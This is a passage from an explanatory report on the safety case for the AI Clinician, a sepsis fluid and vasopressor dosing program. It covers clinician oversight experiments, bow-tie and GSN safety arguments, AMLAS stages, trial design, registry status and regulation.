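An earlier experiment did include a comparison. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023), 86 intensive-care doctors reviewed patient records on a computer. Each doctor saw some records alone and others with one of three additions: the doses other doctors had given in the same patient state, the AI Clinician's actual dose, or that dose with an explanation. The table compares the doses doctors chose with each addition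 to those chosen for the same patients by doctors who saw the record alone.

| Extra information | Shift in fluid (mL/hour) | Shift in vasopressor (micrograms/kg/min) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| AI's dose | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI's dose with explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

AI advice shifted prescriptions significantly with or without an explanation, but other doctors' doses did not. Adding the explanation made no measurable difference. It listed the five features that made the patient most typical of the assigned group, which explains the grouping better than it explains the dose, and some doctors found the list physiologically implausible. Doctors' ratings of the explanation's usefulness didn't predict whether they followed the advice, so a developer can't use such ratings to show that an explanation works.

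In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues found a similar result when they tested 24 American clinicians with a rebuilt AI Clinician on cases where its advice differed from usual practice. Explanations made the clinicians more confident and the program seem more useful, but didn't make the clinicians agree with it more often. Greater confidence without better decisions would itself be a hazard. The review *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* (2026) describes a randomized study in which a biased model made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate and explanations did not fully correct this. On this evidence, a safety case shouldn't count explanations as a safeguard until someone has tested them on errors they could reveal.

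### Errors that are easier to miss

The 83% probably overstates how well doctors would do on a ward. The researchers deliberately made the unsafe doses extreme, because smaller errors are open to dispute. For patient 2, the unsafe vasopressor dose was eight times the safe one. A recommendation of 0.2 for the same patient might go unnoticed and cause harm.

The test conditions also made unsafe advice easier to catch. Doctors saw one patient at a time, with no interruptions or time limit. They knew that nobody had yet tested the program on current patients, which is a good reason to be suspicious. A third of the advice was unsafe, so anyone who noticed the first bad dose had reason to look for another, whereas a doctor on a ward might see dozens of sensible recommendations before a dangerous one.

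Doctors also made only one decision per patient, so the experiment couldn't show whether they would notice harm that builds up over several doses. Choosing an exact hourly dose may have made the task harder, though, because it was unfamiliar to doctors who normally leave the adjustments to the nurse.

Doctors have done much worse in experiments with more believable errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. The share of wrong suggestions was similar in the Imperial study, so the rarity of errors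 can't explain the difference. The radiologists may have done worse partly because they saw ten correct suggestions first, compared with one in the Imperial study, and partly because the errors looked like reasonable readings of the image.

Some doctors who seem to defer to an AI's mistake would have made the same mistake without it. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026), doctors gave the AI's wrong diagnosis in 29 of the 51 consultations where they could see it (57%). When the researchers hid the AI's suggestions, doctors made the same mistake as the AI in 19 of 47 consultations (40%), and the difference was not statistically significant. The AI Clinician learned from doctors' records, so it will tend to make mistakes that doctors also make, which are the ones a doctor is least likely to catch.

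Asking doctors how much they trust a recommendation won't show whether they would reject an unsafe one either. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (2026), a pilot study in which most participants were nurses, participants reported less trust in incorrect recommendations but still accepted half of them.

### Poor advice and better decisions

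The most useful comparison is a study of a system that made its own mistakes. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) tested a program that finds the 100 most similar past patients and recommends the treatment after which the fewest died. On 6,928 patients from a newer version of the Boston database, the program's recommendations had a significantly higher estimated value than the doctors' treatment.

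The program's estimated value fell below the doctors' in complex cases, where the plausible treatments varied widely or the patient had abnormal results in many organ systems. That shortfall could be due to chance, but the drop compared with other patients was significant. These estimates use the same kind of weighting as the AI Clinician's 84.5 and deserve the same caution. Still, a program that does well on average but badly in hard cases is a serious concern, because doctors most want help with hard cases.

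The team then gave 228 American critical-care physicians four to six such cases each. Five specialists had already scored every possible treatment, and the team counted how often physicians chose one with the top score. Each physician saw advice in one format and made one decision without advice.

| Advice shown | Chose a best treatment | Expected if they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
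| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

The last column is simulated from the decisions of unaided physicians that happened to agree with the advice. Physicians who saw one recommended treatment did far better than the program would have done alone, and significantly better than physicians who saw options to avoid. They may also have done better than unaided physicians, but that difference was not significant (p = 0.077).

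Physicians using the program chose its exact recommendation 26.8% of the time, while unaided physicians had chosen the same treatment 8.0% of the time. The increase was not significantly smaller when the advice was poor. But in those cases, many physicians seem to have moved to a neighbouring treatment, such as the same fluid plan with a different vasopressor plan, and these treatments were often the best available. For a woman with a kidney infection, the share who decided to start a vasopressor only if fluid failed rose by 24 percentage points. The program couldn't have recommended that plan because it wasn't among its options.

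Sivaraman and colleagues call this advice adaptation, and think that a single surprising recommendation prompted physicians to reconsider the case. Only seven participants said so in their own words, so the explanation is tentative. But it makes the Imperial results harder to interpret, since a doctor who moves partway towards odd advice may be making a mistake or may have usefully reconsidered the case.

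Adapting bad advice can help only if a better treatment is close to it. For a patient who needs a vasopressor dose of 0.09, moving part of the way towards 0.75 is an overdose. The two experiments therefore tested different dangers, and neither tested moderate errors that push a good initial dose in the wrong direction.

### Good advice can look wrong

Doctors in the Imperial study stopped 63 unsafe recommendations and about 44 that the team considered safe, so about four in ten of the recommendations they stopped were safe. That share will be higher where unsafe recommendations are rarer.

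Some of those rejections were probably reasonable. For patient 1, the safe advice was 900 mL of fluid an hour with no vasopressor, but according to the case notes, a doctor might reasonably start both together. If the doctor's own dose was just as good, the patient lost nothing. But a hospital would buy the program expecting its advice to be better than the doctor's, and if it is, each rejection of good advice loses some of that benefit. Doctors who often reject the advice may also start dismissing it without looking.

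Festor and colleagues describe a problem they call the "mysterious oracle dilemma". To improve on current practice, a program must sometimes recommend treatment that doctors wouldn't have chosen. Harmful recommendations also differ from what doctors would have chosen, and a doctor may have little besides unfamiliarity to help tell the two apart. If doctors reject everything unusual, they will avoid the program's worst errors but treat patients much as they did before.

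A doctor's own practice is also an unreliable guide to whether a dose is safe. Among the 19 doctors in the eye-tracking analysis, the first fluid dose differed from the group's mean for the same patient by an average of 217 mL per hour, so a dose that looks alarming to one specialist may be routine for another. Showing what other doctors have done could help. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026), an earlier study by Sivaraman's group, this information led many clinicians to question their first choice. It would help least with advice that is both new and right, because no other doctors would have given that treatment.

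A better experiment would mix a few of the retrained AI Clinician's own unsafe recommendations, many of which are probably less obvious than the invented ones, into a long run of ordinary advice. It would also include unusual doses that an outside panel considers defensible. If doctors stopped the unsafe and the defensible doses at the same rate, they would probably be judging the advice by how unfamiliar it looked.

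## Assembling the safety case and judging readiness for patients

Doctors who stop most bad recommendations are one safeguard among several, and a hospital has to judge whether all of them together are enough. In 2021, Jia and colleagues showed how to present a safety case for the York model. They used bow-tie diagrams to show the safeguards between each cause of harm and the patient, and a structured argument to link the safety claim to its evidence.

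### Bow-tie diagrams

The "top event" at the center of the bow tie is the moment when a hazard gets out of control. The threats that could cause it are on the left, and the possible injuries are on the right. Preventive barriers lie between the threats and the top event, while recovery barriers lie between the top event and the injuries and limit the damage. Each barrier is a group of related controls.

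A sudden drop in a patient's vasopressor dose is an example of a top event. One threat is a kinked line, and the preventive barrier is the infusion pump, whose alarm is the control. If the dose drops anyway, a blood pressure alarm and a nurse who restores the infusion are recovery barriers against a stroke or heart attack.

Jia and colleagues linked two diagrams. In the first, the top event is that the model recommends a sharp change in dose, and the threats are the five causes in its design. An unsuitable cost function, for example, has three controls, including the penalty the team added after the first version failed its test. In the second diagram, the top event is that the patient gets the sharp change. The model's bad recommendation is one of the threats in this diagram, alongside the kinked line and the other causes at the bedside.

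The diagrams contain six barriers, which sounds like plenty. But they work at different times:

| Barrier | When it works | Can it stop a bad recommendation that is already on the screen? |
|---|---|---|
| Design of the model | Before use | No |
| Preparation of the data | Before use | No |
| Evaluation of the model | Before use | No |
| Interpretability | When the doctor decides | Only by helping the doctor |
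| Clinicians and their training | When staff decide and give the dose | Yes |
| Infusion pump | During delivery | Only if someone has set dose limits on it |

The first three barriers make a bad recommendation less likely, but they can't stop one that has already appeared. The pump control that Jia and colleagues name is an alarm that detects a blocked line but not a wrong dose that a nurse has entered correctly. Only the clinicians, with or without an explanation of the recommendation, can then catch the error, so the six barriers amount to a single line of defence against this threat. A separate monitor with fixed dose rules would add a second one that doesn't depend on anybody's attention.

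### From the top claim to one piece of evidence

Jia and colleagues wrote the argument in Goal Structuring Notation, which draws it as a tree. Rectangles hold claims, called goals. Each goal divides into smaller ones, and circles at the bottom of the tree refer to the evidence. A diamond marks a branch still to be developed.

One path through the tree runs as follows:

| Goal | Claim | Other branches at this level |
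|---|---|---|
| G0 | The risk of giving fluids and vasopressors in sepsis is controlled | – |
| G1 | The risk of giving vasopressors is controlled | G2, fluids: undeveloped |
| G3 | The hazard of a sudden change in dose is controlled | G4, the other vasopressor hazards: undeveloped |
| G5 | The barriers against a sudden change are diverse and effective | – |
| G7 | The evaluation supports the model | G6 and G8–G11, the other five barriers |
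| Evidence | Patients with a large change: 3% under doctors, 35% with the original model, 8% with the modified one | – |

The team chose the word "controlled" because nobody can eliminate the risk in treating sepsis.

The top claim, G0, is true only if every branch below it is. The hazard analysis found six vasopressor hazards, but the argument develops only one of them and nothing for fluids. The published argument therefore doesn't support G0, and Jia and colleagues acknowledge this by marking the gaps with diamonds. This is an advantage of the notation over an ordinary report, where nothing marks a missing analysis.

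The developed branch has weaknesses too. Whether the figures under G7 count as "effective" depends on a limit that nobody set beforehand.

The branch for model design, G8, has a different problem. One of its goals is that the patient features are sufficient to control sudden changes, and the goal beneath it is that the team added a feature for the relative change in dose. Adding the feature was sensible, but that doesn't show that it worked. An argument can look thorough even when much of its evidence is of this kind, so it's worth checking whether each circle describes an activity or a result.

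For the clinicians (G6) and the pump (G11), the team relied on existing hospital safeguards and described no new evidence. The 2025 Imperial simulation would now belong under G6, although it tested invented recommendations rather than the York model's.

### A worked example of two barriers

The same approach can be tried on the AI Clinician's four unsafe scenarios, with retraining as one barrier and the doctor as the next. The illustrative calculation below combines the 2022 counts from Festor and colleagues with the stopping rates from the simulation, although neither study was designed for this.

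| Step | Decision points | Share of points where a scenario applies |
|---|---|---|
| One of the four scenarios applies (assuming no overlap) | 158,028 | 100% |
| The retrained model recommends the unsafe dose | 18,929 | 12.0% |
| The doctor alone fails to stop it (17%) | 3,218 | 2.0% |
| The doctor neither stops it nor asks for senior help (8%) | 1,514 | 1.0% |

On these figures, between 1% and 2% of decisions in dangerous situations would end with the patient getting an unsafe dose from the program. If the data came from the same 17,083 admissions as in 2018, that is one such dose for every 5 to 11 admissions.

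Even that can't be relied on, because multiplying the rates assumes that doctors are equally likely to stop every unsafe dose, whatever the patient and whatever they would have done alone. Doctors themselves made the unsafe choice at about 14% of the same decision points. A doctor who was going to leave a low blood pressure untreated is unlikely to object when the program suggests the same thing.

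Suppose doctors stop 83% of the unsafe doses they wouldn't have chosen themselves, and none of those they would have. The result then depends on how often the program and the doctor make the same mistake:

| Share of the program's unsafe doses that the doctor would also have chosen | Unsafe doses that reach patients | Share of points where a scenario applies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,218 | 2.0% |
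| 14%, roughly what chance would produce | 5,417 | 3.4% |
| 50% | 11,073 | 7.0% |
| All | 18,929 | 12.0% |

The true overlap is probably well above 14%, because the program learned from these doctors' records. In scenarios A and C, where blood pressure is very low, doctors made the unsafe choice more than half the time.

The team already has the recorded dose and the recommended dose for every decision point, so it needs no new study to count how many of the 18,929 coincide with an unsafe choice by the doctor. This count would be the easiest to get of all the numbers missing from the safety case.

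The stopping rates also come from simulated doses that were blatantly wrong but broke none of the four rules. The calculation therefore multiplies the frequency of rule-breaking doses by the detection rate for a different kind of error.

Hard cases may weaken both barriers at once. The sepsis program that Sivaraman and colleagues tested did worst in complex cases, where physicians without its advice also disagreed, choosing an average of 7.7 different treatments for the same patient. Warnings aren't a simple fix, because a false alarm can push doctors away from the right dose. When the program in that study wrongly advised against a good treatment, the share of physicians who chose one of the treatments it had warned against fell from 15.5% to 4.1%.

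The calculation also leaves out the doctors' own errors. A doctor may reject the program's unsafe dose but give another unsafe one, or may drop their own bad plan after seeing the program's good advice. A hospital needs to know how many final doses are unsafe with and without the program, which no study has measured on real patients.

### Which stages of AMLAS the team completed

The 2022 study applied York's six-stage method, AMLAS, to the AI Clinician, but not all of it:

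| Stage | What the team did | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Chose four hazards from expert opinion and published research | Partial |
| 2. Safety requirements | Wrote four scenarios with thresholds, but no maximum rate of unsafe choices | Partial |
| 3. Data management | Referred to the 2018 paper | Not addressed |
| 4. Model learning | Retrained the model with penalties | Done |
| 5. Verification | Counted unsafe choices, using the training data | Partial |
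| 6. Deployment | – | Not addressed |

The "partial" ratings are a judgement. Festor and colleagues themselves say that they left out data management and deployment.

The team skipped data management on the grounds that the 2018 paper had already described the data. But that paper came before the safety requirements, so nobody had chosen or checked the data against them. Scenario C, for instance, covers only 661 of 984,269 decision points. If the team had started from the requirement, it could have specified before training how many patients with low blood pressure and low central venous pressure it needed, and from how many hospitals. AMLAS also calls for separate verification data, which would have kept the team from testing the model on its training records.

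The hospital where a system is used matters as much as the patient. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of programs that predict deaths among intensive-care patients with Covid-19. The programs' accuracy depends heavily on which patients a hospital admits to intensive care, and that changes with the number of free beds. A policy learned in Boston could be used on a rather different mix of patients in London.

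In deployment the program runs on live data, so engineers have to find out what it does when a blood test is four hours late, when nobody has measured the central venous pressure, or when a laboratory changes its units. Festor and colleagues thought this work was best left until after more testing on old records. That order is sensible, but it means the 2022 results provide no evidence about these failures.

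Completing all six AMLAS stages wouldn't produce a safety case for using the system on a ward. The AMLAS argument relies on the stated assumption that the learned component has been given the right safety requirements, which the safety case for the whole system has to prove. The criteria for acceptable risk also come from outside AMLAS, and can be based on a comparison with current practice, an existing standard or the views of people who know the setting. Current practice would be an awkward benchmark here because doctors often left severe low blood pressure untreated.

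### Silent running, a pilot and a trial

Zhao arranges the evidence for medical reinforcement learning as a ladder with six steps: a sound definition of the problem, data that can support the comparison, an estimate of the policy's value, stress tests, studies in the clinic, and monitoring for as long as the program is in use. The published safety work on the AI Clinician mostly covers the first four steps, and its evidence for some of them is not very strong.

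In silent running, the program receives live patient data but the doctors on duty don't see its advice. This tests the data feeds and shows how often the program recommends an unsafe dose for current patients. It's cheap and nearly free of risk, but it can't show how doctors would react to the advice, or how well the program would work once its advice had affected treatment. Zhao points out that a policy has to be reliable in the situations it creates, as well as in those that doctors created. If doctors follow a program that recommends less fluid, after a day it will be advising on patients who have had less fluid, and the records may contain few such patients.

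In a supervised pilot, a few doctors see the advice but keep full control. The pilot can show whether they have time to read the advice, how often they override it, and whether they start to rely on it. It's usually too small to provide much evidence about rare errors. If 50 patients received six recommendations each and none did harm, the true rate of harm could still be about 1% per recommendation.

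Only a trial can show whether patients do better, and its size depends on the expected benefit. If the program halved deaths, from 16.4% to about 8%, as the 2018 estimate implied, a simple randomized trial would need only about 230 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. On the same assumptions, detecting a fall to 14.4%, which would still be impressive for a dosing policy, would take about 5,100 in each group. A fairly modest trial could therefore refute the 2018 estimate, but detecting a realistic benefit would take a very large one.

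Jia and colleagues describe a debate about whether such trials are practical. Running two workflows on one ward may confuse staff, and doctors who treat both groups might apply what they learned from the program to patients treated without it. Randomizing whole units avoids these problems but requires more patients. Some researchers prefer to compare outcomes before and after a hospital introduces the program. That is easier, but sepsis mortality can change for other reasons, such as a bad flu season.

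Jia and colleagues suggest checking after launch whether sepsis mortality has changed significantly. This check alone would be slow to detect problems. With 1,000 patients before launch and 1,000 after, and a mortality of about 16%, only a change of about 3 percentage points or more would be statistically significant. Weekly counts of unsafe recommendations, overrides and sudden dose changes would reveal problems much sooner.

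### Has any patient been treated on its advice?

The National Institute for Health Research (NIHR) funded a prospective evaluation of the AI Clinician under award AI_AWARD01869. Imperial planned the clinical work as two studies, XP1 and XP2.

The Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1* describes a test in two NHS trusts in "shadow mode", in which the doctors on duty do not receive the results. A second stage would show clinicians the recommendations. The study received a favourable ethics opinion in January 2022, and the Imperial team said that year that the program had entered prospective evaluation in four British intensive-care units.

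*AI Clinician XP2*, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's copy of the later study's registry entry, describes XP1 in the past tense. In XP1, off-duty intensive-care doctors reviewed batches of patient data with the names removed, and the team developed software to connect the program to live records. According to the entry, which gives no figures, this let the investigators check the algorithm's safety in current British patients.

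XP2 was to be the first study to run the program at the bedside in real time, in four units across two London trusts. Its target was 64 participants, including both doctors and patients. Only senior doctors could take part, and studies with nurses would come later. According to MedPath's *AI Clinician XP2*, the team would record how often the system failed or responded late and how much of the data it needed was available. Doctors would say whether each dose seemed appropriate, whether they would change their prescription because of it, and whether they would step in if a machine were about to give it.

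The registry classes XP2 as observational, but doctors could change a patient's prescription after seeing the advice, so XP2 was the first point at which the program could have affected someone's care.

Whether it got that far is unclear. The planned dates were 28 February to 30 June 2023, and both copies of the entry still list recruitment as not yet begun. AI Analytics' *AI Clinician XP2*, retrieved in June 2026, gives the status as "unknown" and the last update as 28 February 2023. The entry for XP1 from Imperial College London has the same status. "Unknown" usually means that the sponsor stopped updating the entry, so the study may have run. None of these records reports results from either study or shows that any patient has received a dose on the AI Clinician's advice.

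The registry entries also don't identify which version of the program the team used. XP1's results can count as evidence only for the version it ran, whether that was the original model or the retrained one.

### What the rules ask for in late 2026

Dose-recommending software has to satisfy rules for health IT and rules for medical devices, and in the EU also a law on AI:

| Rule | Who has to comply | What it asks for |
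|---|---|---|
| DCB0129 (NHS in England) | The manufacturer | A hazard log and a safety case for the product |
| DCB0160 (NHS in England) | The hospital | A hazard log and a safety case for the product as used there |
| UK medical device rules | The manufacturer | Evidence that the device is safe and performs as intended |
| US medical device law | The manufacturer | Evidence of safety and effectiveness for the intended use |
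| EU AI Act | Mainly the manufacturer | Risk management, suitable data and effective human oversight |

The two NHS standards are the closest match to the York work. A hospital must write its own safety case even if the manufacturer has written one, because the hospital decides who sees the advice, when, and with how much senior cover. Jia and colleagues note that the standards were written for conventional software, which programmers write line by line. Laher, Brackstone and colleagues (2022) make the same criticism of the rules for medical software in general. A hospital could comply with DCB0160 and still have no evidence about the training data, unless its assessor asked for it.

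In the UK, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates the device, while the Care Quality Commission and other health regulators look at how hospitals use it. Habli, Sujan and Lawton (2024), in *Moving beyond the AI sales pitch*, warn that approving a device doesn't guarantee safety, because safety depends on the workflow around it. They add that approving a product as a fixed type works poorly for software that developers may retrain. Under NHS guidance, a human should make the final decision, which can leave the doctor legally liable for an error they had little chance of noticing.

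British rules on AI in healthcare are under review, and a commission set up by the MHRA has taken evidence on a new framework, according to the charity Patient Safety Learning. At a discussion of future regulation, one speaker argued that the level of risk should depend on the decision involved rather than the technology. The AI Clinician is a good example, because a wrong entry in its policy could kill a patient even though the policy is simple by the standards of 2026. The finished policy is little more than a table that matches 750 kinds of patient to 25 treatments.

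In the United States, some decision-support software for doctors falls outside device regulation. One condition is that doctors can independently review the basis for a recommendation rather than relying mainly on the software. The AI Clinician would have difficulty meeting this condition because no doctor can check a Q-value at the bedside, so the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would probably treat it as a device. The FDA can also approve a plan for future changes in advance, which would matter for the AI Clinician because its developers expect to retrain it. Festor and colleagues hoped that their work could support the FDA's approach of overseeing a product through its whole life, but they acknowledged that the two stages they had left out, data management and deployment, are also crucial to that approach.

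The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, classes AI as high-risk if it is a medical device that an outside body must assess. Software that guides vasopressor dosing would almost certainly qualify. The manufacturer must manage risks throughout the product's life, use data that represent the intended patients, and design the system so that people can oversee it and stay alert to automation bias. In late 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these duties and changing how they apply to medical devices, so a developer needs to check which are in force when it applies for assessment.

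None of these rules specifies how many unsafe doses are acceptable or how often doctors must catch them. The manufacturer and the hospital have to propose and defend those limits, and the existing work on the AI Clinician doesn't yet do so.

### Questions for the file

A hospital that received a safety case for this program tomorrow could start with these:

1. **Which version is this?** The dose levels changed between 2018 and 2022, so every result should name its version.
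2. **What exactly is the claim?** It should specify the patients, the staff, the level of autonomy and the hospital. Every undeveloped branch of the argument needs an owner and a date.
3. **What result would have counted as a failure?** The limits should be older than the results, and somebody other than the developers should have agreed to them.
4. **How often do the program and the doctors make the same mistake?** Without this number, nobody should multiply their error rates together.
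5. **Which safeguard still works if the doctor isn't paying attention?** Zhao argues that firm clinical exclusions shouldn't exist only as large penalties in training, because the program can trade them away for a higher score.
6. **What did silent running find?** The file should give the rate of unsafe recommendations in British patients, and how often the program lacked the data it needed.
7. **Which versions did the developers reject, and why?** Zhao wants this in every report. If a team tried 20 penalties and reported one, the reader should know.
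8. **Who can switch it off?** The pilot needs a stopping rule, a named person with the authority to apply it at three in the morning, and a way to return to normal care without interrupting anyone's infusion.
9. **What happens after the next retraining?** A new policy can make new mistakes even if its average improves, so the hospital should know which tests the developers will repeat before it goes live.
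10. **Is the dose really the problem here?** Habli and colleagues point out that existing systems already identify many deteriorating patients, but that the warning doesn't always lead to treatment. If patients on a ward mostly come to harm because antibiotics arrive late, a better dose of norepinephrine won't help them much.
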